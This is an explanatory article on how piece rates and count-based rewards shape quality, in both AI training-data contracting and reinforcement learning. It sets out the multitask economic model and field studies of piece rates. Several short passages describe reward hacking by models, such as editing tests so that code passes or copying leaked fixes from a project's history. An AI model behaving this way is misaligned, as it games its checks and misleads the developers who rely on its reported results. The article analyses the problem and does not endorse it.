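# Volume-based rewards in AI training and data contracting: how they are gamed and what happens to quality

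## What volume-based rewards are and where AI development uses them

A volume-based reward is a payment, or a score in AI training, that rises with the number of units produced. The familiar form is the piece rate, or pay per task, which is a fixed sum for each shirt, parcel or form. AI developers pay piece rates for much of their training data, to people who label images, compare chatbot answers or write practice problems. They also use volume-based rewards in one form of training, where the model's score depends on things a computer can count, such as the number of software tests its code passes.

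Two roles recur in every case. The principal sets the reward and wants the work done well. The rewarded party is whoever or whatever the reward acts on: a worker, a company or a model. (Economists call the rewarded party the agent, a word that AI developers use for software that acts on its own.)

Principals reward counts because counts are easy to check. Anyone can see that a labeller has delivered 400 labels, but to find out how many are right, somebody may have to do the work again. The count can therefore rise without a matching rise in value, and this happens in two ways. Metric gaming means raising the measured quantity in ways that do not raise what the principal wants. Quality decay is a fall in the value of each unit when volume is rewarded and quality is measured weakly or not at all. Either can happen without the other. A translator who invoices one document as two is gaming the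 count, but the translation is no worse. Quality can also decay simply because a labeller hurries, with no attempt to game the count. Economists explain much of this with the multitask model, in which paying for a measured part of a job draws effort away from an unmeasured part.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the problem more generally. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. In the early 1970s, central banks targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily, and the relationship then broke down, most visibly for the measure they had chosen. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) drew on Britain's troubled experience after a change of policy in 1971. In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart says he made the remark in Sydney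 in 1975 as a humorous throwaway line, with some limited observation behind it but no deeper analysis. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The law describes a tendency and doesn't specify how large the effect is or under what conditions a count stays reliable.

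### Five responses to a count

Besides working harder, a party rewarded for volume can raise its count in five ways: taking less care over each unit, choosing easy units, splitting or padding units, fabricating units, and tampering with the counter.

People most often respond to volume-based rewards by taking less care. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, they conducted quick, ineffective interviews. In a guide for AI developers, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to make training data, warns that people paid per task rush through the instructions and do the minimum to stay out of trouble. Mercor recommends hourly pay and has an interest in that advice because it takes a fixed percentage of what its contractors earn, but it also concedes in the guide that hourly workers have little reason to be quick.

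People rewarded for volume may choose the easiest units, so each unit is sound but the set contains too few hard ones. When employment offices counted placements, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Mercor describes labellers who skip tasks that look long, which leaves the buyer with a skewed set. Buyers usually check labellers with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the real ones. These checks miss the skew because the labels are correct. Yet Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build training tasks, explain that a model learns nothing from a task it always solves, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones.

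Splitting and padding change the amount of work or bulk in each unit. In the stock example from Soviet planning, a nail factory with a target in tons made the largest nails it could, and one with a target in pieces made the smallest. A language model whose score rises with the length of its answers can pad them by adding words.

A unit is fabricated when no work was done to produce it, or when the work done was not what the principal is paying for. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who studied American policing in the 1960s, believed that some burglars, in exchange for lighter punishment, confessed to crimes they had not committed, which improved the police's record of solved cases. In data contracting, a contractor may pass off a chatbot's output as expert judgement. A researcher at a newer AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that guarding against this is part of the grunt work of buying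 data. Similarly, a model asked to fix a software bug may search the project's later history, find the fix that a human programmer eventually made, and copy it. The tests pass and the code may be correct, but training has reinforced the search for leaked answers.

Tampering means changing the measurement rather than the work. A police force can leave a complaint unrecorded until it has solved the case. A model that can edit the tests for its own code could weaken them until the code passes. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a trained model gets a high score without doing the intended work, whether through tampering or other means. It remains a problem with current models.

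Less care differs from the other four in that the extra units are real. A principal may benefit overall even though each unit is worth less on average. Whether that happens depends on how much harm an error does, which depends on the stage of model development at which it occurs.

### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model adds "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about senators, executive orders and the calendar of 2009. Pretraining uses no volume-based reward, because the training signal depends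 on how well the model predicts each token and not on how much text it produces.

Developers next collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and train the model to imitate the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods were reused for ChatGPT with slight changes, belongs to a generation of models that needed about 10,000 demonstrations, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3, a later open model from the research institute Ai2, used about a million, mostly from other models. Vendors of human-written demonstrations are rewarded for volume under pay per task, where they charge a fixed price for each pair of prompt and answer. The market for easier human-written demonstrations has shrunk. According to Lambert, models now produce better demonstrations than most human writers can supply at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems.

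Demonstrations show a model one acceptable answer. Comparisons tell it which of two answers is better, and they are often easier for a person to provide. The developer uses them to train a reward model, a second model that reads an answer and gives it a numerical score. The scores have a definite meaning. If answers A and B receive scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

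P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance. Here again, the labeller may be paid by volume, earning a fixed sum for each comparison.

The developer then turns to reinforcement learning (RL), training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to raise

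average score − β × (distance from the starting model).

The second term penalises drift from the pre-RL model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and optimising too far for that proxy produces poor answers that score highly.

This formula scores each answer as a whole and includes no measure of volume. But if the people who compared the answers tended to prefer longer ones, the reward model will have learned that preference and will reward length. Lambert lists length bias among the difficulties of the method.

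The newest stage replaces the reward model, wholly or in part, with a check on the result. Maths answers are compared with the known solution, and code is run against tests. The grader is whatever assigns the score in training, whether a reward model, a set of tests, a rubric or a person. Lambert treats DeepSeek's R1 as the clearest documented recipe for a reasoning model. R1 went through a long run of RL on problems with checkable answers, then imitation of about 800,000 selected samples, then a last round of RL that used both checkable problems and ordinary reward models.

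The grader's design determines how much such a reward depends on volume. A grader rewards volume within a task if it gives partial credit for each test passed or each rubric item met. Adding up scores for separate reasoning steps has the same effect, since more steps can then bring more reward. A grader that gives one point only if all the tests pass does not reward volume within a task, although points still accumulate over many tasks.

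### Who earns what along the way

AI developers need data and are limited more by time than by money. They buy the data from vendors, which recruit contractors to produce it. Prominent vendors include Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. The contractors write demonstrations, comparisons and tasks, and reviewers, who are often contractors themselves, check them.

These vendors once sold mainly labels. They now also sell RL tasks, each with a prompt and a grader, and the simulated software in which the model attempts them. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 a task, though a task can occasionally cost $20,000. They said contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

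Any contract in the data supply chain can pay by volume, whether or not the others do. A vendor that sells by the task may pay its contractors by the hour, or the other way round. Mercor argues that a fixed price per task pushes the vendor towards the cheapest labour and the least review it can get away with, and gives it no reason to tell the customer how it made the data. If Mercor is right, a developer that buys by the task could insist on hourly wages for every contractor, and its vendor would still have a motive to hurry them. Reviewers paid per item checked also gain from rushing, just as labellers paid per item do, and the quality of review then falls along with the quality of the labels.

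In a rare early account from a developer, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired people on two online labour markets. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total. On Upwork, where hourly pay was easy to arrange, the researchers found it easier to encourage very high quality. This is what one would expect from piece rates, but it was an impression from running the project. The two markets also attract different people, and the researchers vetted workers by spot-checking their writing, without measuring how good their choices were.

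### When haste pays the buyer

Suppose a labeller earns $1 per label and can work carefully or hastily. A correct label is worth $3 to the buyer, and a wrong one does c dollars of damage.

| In one hour | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Right labels | 9.5 | 16 |
| Wrong labels | 0.5 | 4 |
| Labeller's pay | $10 | $20 |
| Buyer's gain after pay | $18.50 − 0.5c | $28 − 4c |

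Under a plain piece rate, the labeller doubles her income by hurrying, so she will probably hurry. The buyer gains $9.50 from the extra output but gets 3.5 more errors, so haste leaves the buyer worse off only if each error costs more than about $2.71. If an error costs $1, the buyer nets $24 from the hasty hour and $18 from the careful one. If an error costs $5, the buyer nets $8 from the hasty hour and $16 from the careful one. Quality per label falls by the same amount in both cases, even though the buyer benefits from haste in the first.

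This depends on the buyer wanting every label produced in an hour. Many contracts instead fix the quantity. For an order of 1,000 labels, the buyer pays $1,000 either way and receives 950 correct labels from careful work or 800 from hasty work. Hasty work therefore costs the buyer 150 × ($3 + c), which is $450 even if errors do no damage. The buyer's only gain is delivery in 50 working hours instead of 100.

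The harm an error does varies a great deal between kinds of data. In comparisons, random mistakes may do fairly little harm, because a reward model is trained on tens of thousands of choices and the noise partly cancels. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, yet the best reward model trained on those workers' choices picked the better answer in 86% of cases on a separate test, for which others had reported a mean human score of 75%. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer do not cancel. The researchers noticed that workers often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. The reward model, in turn, scored fluent answers with subtle errors well above honest admissions of ignorance. Haste seems likely to produce errors of this kind, because hurried labellers skip the checking.

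Faulty RL tasks can waste even more money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the startup Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. A faulty task that cost $200 can therefore waste twelve times its price in computing, not counting any harm from what the model learned from a broken grader.

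## The theory of paying for one part of a job (1975–1992)

The management scholar Kerr described the problem in 1975, well before economists had a model of it. In the updated version of his article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), he observed that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Many organisations nevertheless reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another.

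Universities, for instance, hope that professors will teach well but reward them for publications, which are easier to document. A large insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but rarely when they were overpaid. The company also tracked the share of claims paid within two days, so staff had little reason to write to a doctor for clarification. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" In the 1995 version, Kerr added an example closer to the piece rate, in which managers hope for total quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects.

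Kerr partly blamed managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards. He thought such standards might work in highly predictable parts of an organisation but would distort behaviour elsewhere. He accepted that some employees care about doing their job well without any formal reward, but called an employer who benefits from this a fortunate bystander. He gave no method for estimating how much of that care an employer would lose by rewarding something else, or for deciding when to accept the loss.

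### The multitask model

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages, which earlier economic models of pay could not do. In those models, a worker had one task and the employer faced one trade-off. Tying pay to output makes people work harder, but it also makes their income uncertain, because output depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that most jobs have several parts and that the employer can measure only some of them. Pay then affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. One of their first examples is a production worker on a piece rate whose employer can easily count the output but can't easily judge its quality.

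In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into quantity, e1, and into quality, e2. For a data labeller, e1 might be the effort of working fast and e2 the effort of checking. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a piece rate a on e1, and nothing on e2. Effort also costs the worker something in tiredness and stress, which the model expresses in money as C(e1, e2). She chooses e1 and e2 to maximise

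fixed pay + a·e1 − C(e1, e2).

The result depends on the shape of C. It is convex, which means roughly that each further bit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The two efforts also compete, so working harder on quantity makes extra care over quality more burdensome. Finally, C is lowest when the worker puts some effort into both quantity and quality. People get bored doing nothing, and many take some pleasure in their work or care about their employer, so a worker on a flat wage still supplies some of each.

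Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, derived the effect of a piece rate in a few lines before they tested it in Chinese factories. The worker adds each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Quantity effort earns a and quality effort earns nothing, so at her best choice

C1 = a and C2 = 0,

where C1 is the cost of a little more quantity effort and C2 the cost of a little more quality effort. If the employer raises the rate by a small amount da, she adjusts both efforts until the two conditions hold again:

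C11·de1 + C12·de2 = da

C12·de1 + C22·de2 = 0.

Here C11 and C22 measure how fast each effort becomes more costly as she does more of it. The cross-term C12 measures how much one effort raises the cost of the other, and it is positive when they compete. From the second equation, de2 = −(C12/C22)·de1. Substituting this into the first gives

de1/da = C22 / (C11·C22 − C12²)

de2/da = −C12 / (C11·C22 − C12²).

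Convexity makes both C22 and the denominator positive, so a higher piece rate raises quantity effort. Because C12 is positive, a higher rate also lowers quality effort.

A specific cost function makes this easier to see:

C = ½(e1 − 1)² + ½(e2 − 1)² + ½(e1 − 1)(e2 − 1).

The cost is lowest at e1 = e2 = 1, so that is what the worker does on a flat wage. C11 and C22 are both 1 and C12 is ½, which gives

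e1 = 1 + 4a/3 and e2 = 1 − 2a/3.

At a piece rate of 0.6, quantity effort rises to 1.8 and quality effort falls to 0.6. If the worker kept quality effort at 1 while quantity effort was 1.8, its marginal cost to her would be 0.4 and it would earn her nothing. She therefore reduces it to 0.6, where its marginal cost is zero.

### Unpaid care and competing efforts

The result depends mainly on two assumptions, that workers give some care unpaid and that the two efforts compete. The table shows what the worker chooses when either assumption fails. The first three rows use the cost function above with different cross-terms. In the last row the cross-term is ½ again, but the cost is lowest at zero effort, and effort can't be negative.

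| | Flat wage: quantity, quality | Piece rate of 0.6: quantity, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts compete (C12 = ½) | 1, 1 | 1.8, 0.6 |
| Efforts are independent (C12 = 0) | 1, 1 | 1.6, 1 |
| Efforts help each other (C12 = −½) | 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| Efforts compete, no unpaid effort | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0 |

When working on quantity makes it easier to work on quality, a reward for quantity alone raises quality too. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss this possibility for teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The case for rewarding test scores gets stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, and weaker if the two compete for the teacher's energy. This depends on how one kind of teaching affects the effort the other takes, not on whether the school values the two more in combination.

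In labelling, speed and accuracy may help or hinder each other. A labeller who memorises the guidelines to avoid looking things up may become both faster and more accurate. But double-checking takes minutes that she could spend on the next item. The sign of C12 may therefore differ between tasks, and even between stages of the same job, and theory alone can't determine it.

A piece rate can reduce quality only if workers take some care without being paid for it, because a worker who takes none supplies no quality on a flat wage either. In one-task models, economists could ignore what people do without incentives because it didn't affect the best contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that it can matter a great deal when there are several tasks. Kerr treated unpaid care as the employer's good luck, and a piece rate puts that care at risk. It is natural to assume that people take such care,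 but much less obvious that a language model in training does.

As Hong and colleagues point out, the model also describes only a single interaction, whereas workers who expect their employer to notice quality eventually may keep it up even though the contract does not pay for it. A labeller who hopes for more work next month, for example, has a reason to be careful that the model's a does not include. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

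### How high the piece rate should be

A fall in quality does not make the piece rate a mistake. Holmstrom and Milgrom look for the rate that maximises the joint gain, meaning the value of the work to the employer minus the worker's costs of effort and of an uncertain income. When the employer can measure only quantity, that rate is

a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)).

B1 is the value to the employer of a little more effort on quantity, and B2 is the value of a little more effort on quality. The numerator is the value of extra quantity minus the value of the quality the worker gives up to produce it. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of random error in measured output. The best rate is lower if measured output is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

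With the cost function from the example and no risk, the formula reduces to a = B1 − ½B2. If a unit of either effort is worth 1 to the employer, the best piece rate is 0.5, which brings the joint gain to about 2.17, compared with 2 on a flat wage. Someone who thought only about quantity would set the rate at 1, paying the worker the full value of her extra output. The joint gain would then be back at 2, because the lost quality and the extra strain cancel out the whole benefit of the extra quantity.

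If quality effort is worth twice as much as quantity effort, the best piece rate is zero. If it is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative rate, meaning the employer would do best to charge the worker for each unit she produces. This is rarely practical, since a worker can usually produce or report less without any loss to herself. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers may do best to pay nothing for a desirable activity even when they can measure it perfectly.

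These figures come from adding the value of quantity to the value of quality. For many products, multiplying them makes more sense, because care affects the worth of every unit. If the value of the work is e1 × e2, the best rate in the example falls to about 0.21. At a rate of 0.6, the employer still gets slightly more value than on a flat wage (1.08 instead of 1), but the extra strain on the worker amounts to a loss of 0.24, so the two sides together are worse off. An employer who looked only at the value of the output would miss this until workers demanded higher pay or left.

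When the best rate is 0.5 for quantity and nothing for quality, an employer who pays it is rewarding A while hoping for B, and is right to do so. Boettger and Greer (1994) defended the practice on other grounds in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argued that modern organisations, including some that Kerr had criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. Their argument is about conflicting goals and the multitask model is about measurement, but under either account an inconsistent reward does not by itself show that someone has made a mistake.

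### When a flat wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a more extreme result by assuming that the burden of work depends only on total hours, not on how the worker divides them among tasks. Their example is a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice. If the owner pays even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on detail earns less than an hour spent on finishing early, so the contractor spends no time on detail. If a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, the owner should pay a flat sum, even if the contractor does not mind risk. On flat pay, the contractor works the hours he is happy to give and does not care how he divides them, so he may as well do what the owner asks.

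The two economists used this to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion but contracts for remodelling homes seldom do, even though remodelling delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction is more standardised, and its buyers can specify and monitor quality better. Another plausible explanation they mention is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify any deadline clause.

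The result holds only if the two efforts are perfect substitutes. In the quadratic example they are weaker substitutes, and a small piece rate reduces care only a little. When Holmstrom and Milgrom allow a general quadratic cost in a related model of employees, the best rate is not necessarily zero. The theory therefore broadly supports weak incentives where quality is hard to measure, but it supports flat pay only where the efforts are very close substitutes or where the unmeasured part of the job is worth a good deal more than the measured part. In a survey of the field, Prendergast (1999) predicted that employers will seldom use explicit performance pay in complex jobs, because workers in those jobs have many ways to shift their effort.

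### Changing the job instead of the pay

An employer who wants strong incentives can sometimes reorganise the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The employer does best to make only one worker responsible for each task, giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The worker with the easily measured tasks gets stronger incentives and works harder, and she can't neglect the hard-to-measure tasks because they belong to someone else. In data labelling, this might mean paying labellers by the item and reviewers by the hour.

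Dividing up tasks works less well for quantity and quality than for most pairs of tasks. The two economists admit that employers cannot always separate them, since a worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. A reviewer can catch some of a labeller's mistakes, but the labeller still decides how carefully to read each item. The economists describe their model as a first pass that exaggerates how freely employers can divide up tasks.

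Better measurement is a more direct solution, since an employer who can observe quality can pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and that firms that use them often monitor quality carefully. An employer can also discourage workers from doing other things during working hours. The model implies that this takes tighter rules for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, who loses money by running personal errands.

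Ownership also affects how strong an incentive should be. In the American fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% and kept the rest of their sales, while managers of otherwise very similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive on sales or profit. In their model, a franchisee also benefits if the restaurant keeps its value, so she has a reason to look after it however strongly she is rewarded for today's sales. A salaried manager has no such stake, so a strong reward for sales would lead him to neglect the restaurant's long-term value. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a similar explanation for why a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage.

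A freelance labeller on a piece rate doesn't fit this pattern well. She has the strong incentive of an independent business but no lasting stake in what she makes, because the buyer keeps the data. She loses nothing by making an error unless someone traces it back to her and she loses future work as a result.

### Measures that reward useless actions

In the examples so far, the measured part of the job is real work, and the harm comes from what the worker neglects. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that pay for something other than what the employer ultimately wants. He showed that such contracts do not generally lead workers to act in the best way, even when the workers are indifferent to risk. How much the best contract can achieve depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective. He applied this analysis to the gaming of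 performance measures, among other topics.

Suppose a worker can do useful work, u, and padding, g. Each unit of either adds one to the count, but only useful work has value, at 1 per unit. Her cost of effort is ½u² + ½g². If the employer pays b per unit counted, she sets both u and g equal to b, so half the count is padding. The joint gain is the value of the useful work minus the cost of both efforts, or b − b². It peaks at 0.25, when b = ½. If padding were impossible, the best rate would be 1 and the joint gain would be 0.5. With padding possible, a rate of 1 reduces the joint gain to zero.

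The easier it is to pad, the weaker the incentive should be. If a unit of padding effort adds two to the count, the best rate falls to 0.2 and the joint gain to 0.1. Useful work and padding do not compete in this example, because doing more of one does not make the other harder. The loss comes entirely from the effort that the reward draws into worthless padding.

The example also has no random error. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) later used a multitask model to treat distortion and risk as separate properties of a performance measure. An employer can often reduce random error by averaging over more units or a longer period, but averaging does not reduce distortion, because even a perfectly accurate count includes the padding.

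## Field studies of pay and targets for quantity (1990s–2026)

Economists can't use the multitask model to predict how far quality will fall when employers reward quantity, so they have studied the question in real workplaces. Most found that output rose and quality more or less held, but in an experiment in Chinese factories, defects rose steeply. The differences between that experiment and the other studies suggest when an employer should worry about quality.

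### Safelite's windshields

The best-known success of piece rates is at Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, new managers moved its installers from hourly wages to about $20 per piece of glass fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers over 19 months. They fitted an average of 2.69 pieces a day on hourly wages and 3.23 on piece rates.

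Demand for car glass varies with the weather and the amount of driving, so Lazear adjusted for month and year and estimated a gain of 36%. When he compared each installer only with himself, the gain was 20%, which he attributed to the incentive. The rest came largely from changes in who worked there. After the switch, the most productive installers became less likely to leave, relative to the others, and new recruits were more productive than earlier ones after adjusting for experience.

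In the journal version, which has the same title, Lazear (2000) put the rise in output per worker at 44%. Much of the difference may arise because the 1996 estimates are differences in logarithms, where 0.36 corresponds to a rise of 43% and 0.20 to a rise of 22%. Incentives account for about half of the gain whether it is measured in logarithms or percentages.

Haste could easily have hurt quality, but a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon afterwards, and Safelite knows who fitted it. The installer must refit it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he gets any more paid jobs. Safelite also uses peer pressure. When a customer reports a defect, the shop picks one of its installers at random to do the repair unpaid. Everyone at the shop knows who did the original job, and colleagues press a careless installer to improve or resign.

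Under these rules, an installer who hurries risks losing money. Suppose a job takes two hours and pays $20, and replacement glass costs $100. Hurrying might save him 15 minutes, worth $2.50, but if the windshield breaks, he loses $100 for the glass and $20 worth of time. Hurrying therefore pays only if it raises the chance of a break by less than about two percentage points. In effect, Safelite pays only for sound windshields, although the rules can't penalize a fault that never shows. Lazear's 1996 discussion of quality explains the rules but gives no count of defects, so it is better evidence of how a firm can protect quality than of how well Safelite did so.

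### A one-day bonus in five Chinese factories

Hong and colleagues, whose derivation of the multitask result appears above, studied what workers do when nobody can trace a fault to them. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions in five firms in Fujian, a province in south-eastern China. The 126 workers were regular employees who packed clocks, alarms and GPS accessories or did simple assembly on clock parts. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the units and did not record who had made those units.

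Each session began with a few hours of ordinary work to establish a baseline. Half of the workers then received a letter announcing a bonus for that day, and the rest received one that only thanked them for their hard work. In the next round the two groups swapped. The bonus paid a fixed sum for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% higher than baseline output. In one clock factory, for example, workers earned 0.2 yuan for each unit beyond 700 an hour. Bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay. Inspectors secretly checked every unit, in a separate room or after the workers had gone home, and counted each worker's defects hour by hour. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

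Three of the firms normally paid an hourly wage and two paid piece rates, and the bonus affected the two groups differently. Among workers on hourly wages, it raised output by 50.1% over the baseline and the defect rate by 97.2%. Among workers on piece rates, it raised output by 4.9% and produced no statistically significant change in defects. When Hong and colleagues later compared the bonus with the thank-you letter instead of the baseline, output among the hourly workers was 29.0% higher and the defect rate 97.0% higher. In the 2018 journal version, they again found a statistically significant loss of quality only under flat base pay.

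If 2 units in 100 were faulty at the start, then under the first pair of percentages the number of sound units made in the same working time would rise from 98 to about 144, and the number of faulty units from 2 to about 6. But these percentages are also differences in logarithms, and converting them to ordinary percentages gives rises of 65% in output and 164% in the defect rate.

The defect figure has another weakness. In about a quarter of the hours observed, a worker made no defects. Zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one ten-millionth to every defect rate. This makes an hour that goes from no defects to a 1% defect rate count almost 17 times as much as an hour in which the rate doubles. They report that the size of the added number does not affect the result, and that using the plain defect rate gives a result in the same direction. The direction of the effect therefore looks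 solid, but the simple averages give a better idea of its size.

| Workers on hourly wages, average per hour | Baseline | Thank-you letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 67.8 | 89.4 | 117.1 |
| Defect rate | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Sound units | 66.5 | 87.3 | 113.4 |
| Faulty units | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The last two rows are approximate because they assume that a unit can have only one defect. But Hong and colleagues counted defects as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, and an alarm could go wrong at several steps. The averages also combine different products.

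On these figures, the defect rate under the bonus was about two-thirds higher than at baseline and a third higher than under the letter. The bonus produced about 26 more sound units an hour than the letter did, and 1.6 more faulty ones. Before counting the cost of the bonus, the employer gains unless one faulty unit does more harm than about 16 sound ones are worth. Hong and colleagues also found that output net of defects rose, but did not examine whether the bonus was profitable. The letter cost almost nothing and accounted for more than two-fifths of the increase in output, so a manager concerned with profit might have used only the letter.

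### Did earlier pay make the difference?

Workers who already earned piece rates hardly responded to the bonus. Hong and colleagues speculate that these workers were already producing close to their limit. The basic multitask model isn't enough to explain this, because in the quadratic example given earlier, a bonus has the same effect whatever the existing piece rate. To account for the smaller response, they assume that the burden of each further bit of effort rises at an accelerating rate, especially for effort on quantity. That seems reasonable for people who were already producing nearly 570 units an hour.

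But the bonus may also have been a weaker incentive for the piece-rate workers, because workers who don't expect to reach a target have no reason to rush towards it. The economists set every target by the same formula, yet the hourly workers reached theirs in 87% of bonus hours and the piece-rate workers in only 31%.

The economists also did not assign the base pay at random. The factories had chosen it to suit their main products, and the tasks in the piece-rate factories had a defect rate of only about 0.1% in every round. The estimate for those workers is so imprecise that its margin of error includes an increase in defects as large as the one among the hourly workers. Earlier pay may well matter, but a comparison of two groups of about 60 workers doing different jobs can't establish that. The Fujian results are therefore weak grounds for concluding that quality can't fall further among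 people who already work on piece rates.

### Faults that someone can trace

Hong and colleagues review several earlier studies that found little or no loss of quality. In field experiments, Shearer (2004) and Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) paid people for quantity and detected no effect on quality. In an experiment in India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2013) found that performance pay for teachers raised the student results it rewarded without harming the others.

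In most of the earlier studies, workers knew that their employer could observe quality, even though the contract did not reward it, and they expected to keep working for that employer. Hong and colleagues argue that the workers' concern for their reputation may have hidden the trade-off between quantity and quality.

The closest comparison comes from one of the same factories, where Hossain and List (2012), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, also offered a bonus for quantity, but for tasks where managers could observe quality. They found no sign that workers sacrificed quality. The tasks and bonus schemes differed between the studies, however, so traceability may not be the only reason for the different results.

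Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) provide cleaner evidence from a study of academic referees. They arranged for the *Journal of Public Economics* to pay referees who submitted their reports before a deadline. Reports arrived sooner, and the referees' advice to the editor, who knows who they are, was as good as before. Their anonymous comments to the paper's authors became slightly shorter. The same people did both parts of the job for the same payment, but only the anonymous part shrank. The effect was small, though, and shorter reports are not always worse.

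A bad unit has consequences for the worker who made it only if someone notices the fault and traces it to that worker. At Safelite, broken glass made faults noticeable, and job records identified who was responsible. In the Fujian factories, managers missed most faults because they inspected so few units, and they could not trace the ones they found to individual workers.

The prospect of future work isn't always enough to protect quality. The Fujian workers were regular employees, and they still let quality slip for one day's bonus, presumably because a faulty clock could not damage their standing. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (2012), which Hong and colleagues cite, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that temporary workers on a piece rate produced better work than those on a flat wage, though neither group had a lasting job to protect. These workers did not know how the employer would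 inspect their output, and may have guessed that someone who pays by the piece also checks the pieces. Workers' beliefs about inspection can therefore matter as much as the inspection itself, at least in a short job where they have little time to learn how their work is checked.

### Checks, fines and the choice of worker

Inspecting every unit is often too expensive, so employers need to know how much checking is enough. Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, studied this question in a job similar to data labelling. They hired 60 university students in Shenzhen as interns to type survey questionnaires into a computer. Another firm had already entered the same questionnaires and checked them twice, so a program could find nearly every mistake, whether or not a supervisor had checked the work.

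The economists randomly assigned the interns to a morning or an afternoon shift. Supervisors checked half of the morning interns each day and a tenth of the afternoon ones. For seven working days, everyone earned a flat 50 yuan a day, and supervisors reprimanded those who failed a check. For the rest of the month, interns earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire and were fined for errors if a supervisor checked them that day.

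Under flat pay, the closely checked interns typed less than the lightly checked ones and made just as many errors. Heywood and colleagues suggest that supervision without any link to pay demotivated them. When the piece rate began, the lightly checked interns typed more and made more errors, as the multitask model predicts. The closely checked interns made fewer errors than before, and their output grew less.

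Both groups had previously received the same flat pay, so earlier pay cannot explain why they diverged. All the closely checked interns worked in the morning, so time of day might explain part of the divergence, although a constant difference between mornings and afternoons would not raise one group's error rate and lower the other's when piece rates began. A harder problem is that everyone switched to piece rates at the same time. With no group left on flat pay, practice or boredom over the month could explain some of the change within each group.

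The fines were small. An intern who completed 50 questionnaires with errors in 4% of the entries would earn 60 yuan if nobody checked her work and 56.4 yuan if somebody did. Lowering her error rate from 4% to 3% would save her an average of 0.45 yuan a day in the closely checked group and 0.09 yuan in the other. Completing one more questionnaire would earn her more than either saving. If the interns had cared only about money, even the closely checked ones would have had little reason to slow down. The fine may have made them take the checks seriously, or they may have disliked being caught.

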